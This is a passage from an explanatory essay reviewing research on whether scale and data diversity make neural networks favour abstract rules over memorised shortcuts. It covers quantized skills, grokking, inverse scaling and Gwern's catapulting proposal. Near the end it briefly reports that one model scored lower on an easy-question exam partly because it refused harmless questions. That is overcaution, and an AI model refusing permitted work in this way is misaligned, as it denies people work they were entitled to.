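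The evidence that models keep early rules for easy cases is only behavioural. Chang and colleagues found that models learned tokens with high *n*-gram probabilities more stably and were less likely to get worse at predicting them later, while predictions for improbable sequences kept changing. They describe pretraining as early *n*-gram learning followed by gradual correction of the cases that *n*-grams get wrong. That pattern would appear whether the old rule still produced the easy answers or a new mechanism had replaced it and gave the same ones.

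Whichever is true, the statistics learned early leave a bias. In Michaelov and colleagues' analysis, even late in training, the models gave common words higher probabilities than the five-word context justified. Larger models showed less of this bias. But earlier studies that Michaelov and colleagues cite found that models can keep completing familiar phrases where the context calls for something else, and that more size and training sometimes make this worse.

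## What larger models and more data change

Gwern's fifth claim is that larger models and datasets make abstract solutions more likely to overtake shallow ones. This is hard to test because model size, the amount of data and the variety of data usually grow together. Extra width and depth can also raise accuracy by averaging out some errors, without changing the rule a network follows.

### Skills learned in order of use

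Scale might add abilities without replacing any. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain why a model's average loss falls smoothly with scale while particular abilities can appear abruptly. They propose that prediction breaks down into discrete skills, or "quanta", each of which a network has either learned or not. A quantum might be a single fact or a whole algorithm. In their model, networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequencies follow a power law.

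Let *p*ₖ be the share of examples that depend on the *k*-th most used skill:

*p*ₖ = *k*^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here α sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose each example depends on one skill, and a missing skill adds *c* bits of loss. A network that has learned the first *n* skills then has an extra loss of

*c* (*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ *c* *n*^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1))

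which is also a power law. With α = 1 and *c* = 1, the first skill covers 61% of examples and the tenth covers 0.6%. The extra loss is 0.058 bits after ten skills and 0.006 bits after a hundred.

Model size and data limit *n* in different ways. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times as large can hold ten times as many skills, and the extra loss falls as *N*^(−α), where *N* is the number of parameters. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs some minimum number of relevant examples to learn a skill, much like the critical dataset size in grokking. Rare skills reach that minimum last, so the extra loss falls only as *D*^(−α/(α+1)), where *D* is the number of examples. If the minimum is 100 and α = 1, a network learns about 78 skills from a million examples and about 780 from 100 million.

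The variety of the data matters because it affects how often examples need each skill. If one example in 16,000 needs a skill, a dataset must have 1.6 million examples to include 100 that need it. If those examples were ten times as common, a dataset of 160,000 would be enough, with no change to the model.

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to compute the parity of a different set of three bits out of 100, and extra input bits indicated which subtask applied. With α = 0.4, the first subtask appeared about 630 times as often as the hundredth. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss fell smoothly.

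The evidence from language models is less conclusive. Across six Pythia models, loss fell with size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but a seventh, larger model did not fit the trend. If that exponent held indefinitely, halving the extra loss would take about 4,200 times as many parameters. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes, so either most tokens depend on many skills or the skills are not discrete. The researchers also grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly each would change the smallest model's weights. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, and the researchers estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

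In this model, a larger network keeps every skill a smaller one has and adds rarer ones, so no skill overtakes another, and an abstract skill comes late only if it is rare. The model also doesn't include cases where either of two rules could be used to answer the same example, such as position or shape for the stars and moons. A growing list of skills would also make loss fall smoothly with scale, so the smooth fall is not evidence for Gwern's contest between sub-models.

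The 2023 paper acknowledges that discreteness is probably its riskiest assumption and that skills may depend on one another. Michaud returned to this dependence in *On the Creation of Narrow AI* (2025), written with Asher Parker-Sartori and Max Tegmark. When complex skills built on simpler ones, networks sometimes needed a broad mixture of tasks to learn one narrow skill, because the simpler tasks provided the steps towards it. In such cases, frequency alone no longer determines the order in which skills are learned. The later paper also found that skills in trained networks often have no separate set of parts that pruning could isolate.

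### Representing a feature and preferring it

A model that has learned a skill may not use it when an easier rule fits the same examples. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured separately whether RoBERTa models had learned a skill and whether they used it. They pretrained 12 models on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which had trained on about 30 billion.

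The researchers then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes, with both a grammatical feature and a surface feature predicting the class. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a". "Cats who eat mice are purring" has such a verb, but "Cats who are eating mice purr" does not. The test sentences reversed the order of "the" and "a", so the two features predicted opposite classes. Pairing four grammatical features with five surface features gave 20 such tasks. A score of 1 meant that a model always followed the grammatical feature, and −1 meant that it always followed the surface feature.

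Control tasks, in which only one feature predicted the class, showed that models could represent the grammatical features after little pretraining. Yet those models relied on the surface features when both kinds predicted the class. Only RoBERTa-base relied on the grammatical ones instead with some regularity. Replacing 0.1% to 1% of the fine-tuning sentences with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule helped shift models towards the grammatical features, and models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these sentences.

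This is some of the best evidence for the order that Gwern describes, and it concerns a preference, which the quantization model leaves out. The result also resembles that of the bird classifiers, which had learned to recognise the bird but gave too much weight to the background. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quantity, because network size and the variety of text also increased at the point where the preference became common. Warstadt and colleagues used smaller networks for some of the smaller datasets to limit overfitting, and they drew all their text from Wikipedia and self-published books. RoBERTa-base also trained on news, web pages and stories. Current language models train on trillions of words, so a requirement of 30 billion is no longer an obstacle for them, though a preference for grammar over word order is little evidence of how they make harder choices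 between rules.

A 2019 study of the Procgen games by Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI comes closer to isolating variety. A program generates the levels of these 16 video games, so researchers can choose how many different levels an agent trains on while keeping the total amount of play fixed. Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, once the number of levels was large enough, adding more also raised scores on the training levels themselves. An agent that was only memorising should have done worse with more levels to learn. As with the number of tasks in in-context learning, training on more levels generally helped more than repeating the same ones. Larger networks also learned faster and did better on new levels.

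### How large a network must be to grok

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer Transformers of many widths on half of the table for division modulo a prime number *p*. The smallest networks learned neither the training set nor the rule within the time allowed. Somewhat larger ones generalised with no delay, even when they had ample capacity to memorise the training set. Only networks larger than these memorised first and generalised later. This is nearly the reverse of the order we might expect if larger networks favour abstract solutions, with small networks memorising and large ones finding the rule.

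Song and Ye explain this as a race between generalising and memorising, which they timed separately. The generalising time is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% accuracy on held-back divisions. The memorising time is the number it needs to fit an equally large set of random answers, which contains no rule to find. To compare networks, they also measured how much random information each could store, about 0.785 bits per parameter. For *p* = 113, the training set holds 6,328 answers of about 6.8 bits each, or 43,000 bits, so about 55,000 parameters would be just enough to store it.

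In their fitted formulas, the generalising time falls as *P*^(−1.11), where *P* is the number of parameters, and the memorising time is proportional to e^(15.5*f*), where *f* is the fraction of the network's capacity that the answers would fill. The table gives approximate times from these formulas for *p* = 113.

| Parameters | Capacity filled | Epochs to generalise | Epochs to memorise random answers |
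|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 50% | 240 | 6,800 |
| 276,000 | 20% | 87 | 65 |
| 552,000 | 10% | 40 | 14 |

The time to memorise and the time to generalise both fall as the network grows, but the time to memorise falls much faster. The largest network in the table would therefore memorise before it generalises, and would still generalise six times sooner than the smallest. A delay in grokking can result from fast memorising, without any slowdown in learning the rule.

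Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the network size at which the two times crossed was strongly correlated with the size at which every run began to show a delay (rank correlation 0.988), but the delay began in networks about 32% smaller than the crossing point. The generalising time is an imperfect measure, since a network may be memorising during the same epochs. Tests with other depths and starting weights were inconclusive.

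More data had the opposite effect from more parameters. The division table for a prime *p* grows roughly as *p*², so it takes longer to memorise as *p* increases. Song and Ye used the fitted formulas to predict that no network size would consistently lead to memorising first for primes above about 168 (uncertainty range 149 to 193). They still found five cases of consistent delay at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. This fits Gwern's argument that an algorithm eventually becomes better than a growing table, although the algorithm's advantage here is learning speed rather than size.

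Larger language models memorise more too. Song and Ye cite a 2022 study by Kushal Tirumala and colleagues in which larger models memorised their training text faster. The same year, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that larger models could also reproduce more of their training text word for word. Gwern writes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that a large model like GPT-3 can memorise whole pages after seeing them once.

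So size by itself does not favour abstraction. It speeds up or makes room for both kinds of solution, as it did in the image generators trained on parity, and the balance between them depends on how much there is to memorise. Some memorising is necessary because facts such as the capital of Russia can't be derived from a rule. In the quantization model, rare facts count as skills too.

### Accuracy that falls and then recovers

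On a few tasks, larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition held in 2022, collected 11 of them. In one, the model is told to complete the quotation "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in the word "heavy". A model that has memorised the proverb is likely to write "fonder", while a very small model may not know it well enough to make that mistake.

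Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tested PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters on these tasks in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022). Accuracy on six of the tasks fell with model size and then rose again in the largest models, while on four it continued to fall. They suggest that such tasks contain an easier distractor task, and that medium-sized models can do only the distractor, while the largest can ignore the distractor and do the real task.

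That is close to Gwern's idea that a shallow rule is displaced once the model is large enough. A moderate increase in size can therefore strengthen a shortcut before a further increase removes it, although four of the tasks showed no sign of this later improvement. The largest PaLM model was also trained with about five times as much computation as the models in the original competition, so the recovery wasn't necessarily due to parameter count alone.

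The size at which an ability appears can also depend on chance. In *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many small Transformers of different sizes. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. On tasks with longer sequences than those in training, networks of the same size tended to form two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. As size increased, the share of networks in each group changed gradually.

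This can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose 40% of the runs at one size reach 100% accuracy and the rest stay at zero, and at the next size 60% succeed. The median run jumps from 0% to 100%, although the average rises by only 20 points. A researcher who trains one network at each size might see a sudden leap, or even a fall. Michaud and colleagues similarly warn that some of the sharp drops they found in the loss on single tokens could be noise, because they had only one Pythia run at each size. When an abstract solution seems to overtake a shallow one at a particular size, scale may only have raised the chance that a given run finds it.

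### Gwern's later proposal

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern argues that networks that know so much still make simple errors few people would make because "too-extensive memorization is the enemy of abstraction". Gradient descent settles into the nearest region of weight settings with a low loss, where the network combines memorised data with statistical shortcuts. The shortcuts work well on ordinary test questions because the same regularities hold there. The true algorithm lies in a distant region, and ordinary training would need an impractically large amount of data to reach it.

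Gwern suggests a very different way to train:

- a model with more than 10 trillion parameters, and perhaps 100 trillion
- about 100 million words of text, heavily filtered and as diverse as possible, with several passes if necessary
- a step size that repeatedly rises and falls, perhaps with strong weight decay

The large steps are meant to "catapult" the network out of its current region, and the small steps then refine whatever it finds. The enormous size is supposed to provide smooth paths between regions and to let the network average over very large families of models. During training, such a network would forget most details and score badly on ordinary benchmarks. It would generalise far better than existing models, but only late in the run.

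Gwern presents the essay as a speculative proposal and reports finding essentially no research on language models above 10 trillion parameters. The essay describes a cheaper test, in which researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems and compare how quickly errors on them fall with scale under catapulting and under standard training. Catapulting might look worse on average but improve faster on the hard problems. Researchers could then examine the network for a valid arithmetic algorithm.

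The later essay differs from *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) more on data than on model size. In the 2020 essay, a network with abundant data has to abandon its table of answers. In the later essay, it can keep improving by adding memories and shortcuts, and only the accumulated effect of rare exceptions eventually forces it to change. Both essays rely on large models, diverse data and a kind of ensemble, but in the later one training must also actively move the network away from the solution it finds first.

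A small dataset can favour memorisation, because a short table takes little capacity to store and small networks tend to keep memorising below the critical dataset size. Gwern relies on diversity and strong regularisation to prevent this, but the small experiments don't establish that either would be enough in a language model. Song and Ye's results give the proposal limited support, because the largest networks also generalised in the fewest epochs on a fixed set of divisions.

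*Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, Goedecke's sympathetic blog post about the essay, mentions two pieces of contrary evidence. BabyLM, a yearly competition to train good models on very little text, has run for four years without producing a leap in generalisation. A model with 9 billion parameters, trained on limited data, also showed no such leap. Goedecke expects Gwern to reply that these models were far too small and perhaps not trained for long enough. That may be right, but one could say the same about almost any failed attempt that was not full-scale, so the arithmetic test is more useful than another small language model.

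### Simple errors in the newest models

The errors that prompted Gwern's essay have become rarer but still occur. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, they averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

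Part of this gap follows from arithmetic. If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on each try, it would get all 16 answers right in 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of families. If it instead always failed on a random 3% of the questions and never on the others, it would succeed on 0.97⁴ = 89% of families. The five best models are much closer to the second case, so most of their errors recur on particular questions.

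Recurring errors may come from shortcuts or from other causes, such as misreading the picture. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A model with a sound procedure would make mistakes like these if it misread the picture, just as noise in a carry signal can spoil a long addition. People also make mistakes, and single human answers to the questions that headed each family were right 91% of the time.

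Reasoning effort also affects consistency. On mathematical and symbolic tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon answered whole families consistently 55% of the time with low effort and 97.5% with high effort, using the same weights. The network could therefore carry out a reliable procedure on most of those tasks, but often didn't when it had less room to reason. On visual tasks, high effort raised consistency only from 67% to 70%.

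Comparing questions within a family doesn't settle the matter either. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the others, which suggests that models seldom lacked the skill altogether. But a shortcut could produce the same pattern if it failed on only one version of the question. Different models tended to fail the same version. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question and mostly succeeded on the other three. They might share a shortcut, or that question's picture might be harder to read.

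A shortcut can also produce perfectly consistent answers. The network that classified stars and moons by position would give the same wrong answer every time the shapes moved. To expose a shortcut, a test has to vary the suspected feature, and the variations in this exam don't target one such feature at a time. The exam also isn't a representative sample of everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed.

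The exam also does not isolate the effect of model size. Each company's larger models were usually more consistent than its smaller ones, but Gemini 4 Neon, from Google's middle tier, scored 86% on whole families, ahead of the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon at 80.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored below the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, largely because it refused some harmless questions.

The clearest sign of shortcuts is in the 8% of wrong answers where the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that Kelly and colleagues had changed. This is the same kind of error as completing the proverb with "fonder", though these models are far more capable than those in the 2022 competition. The figure is approximate because another language model assigned the causes of the errors and the researchers only spot-checked its labels.
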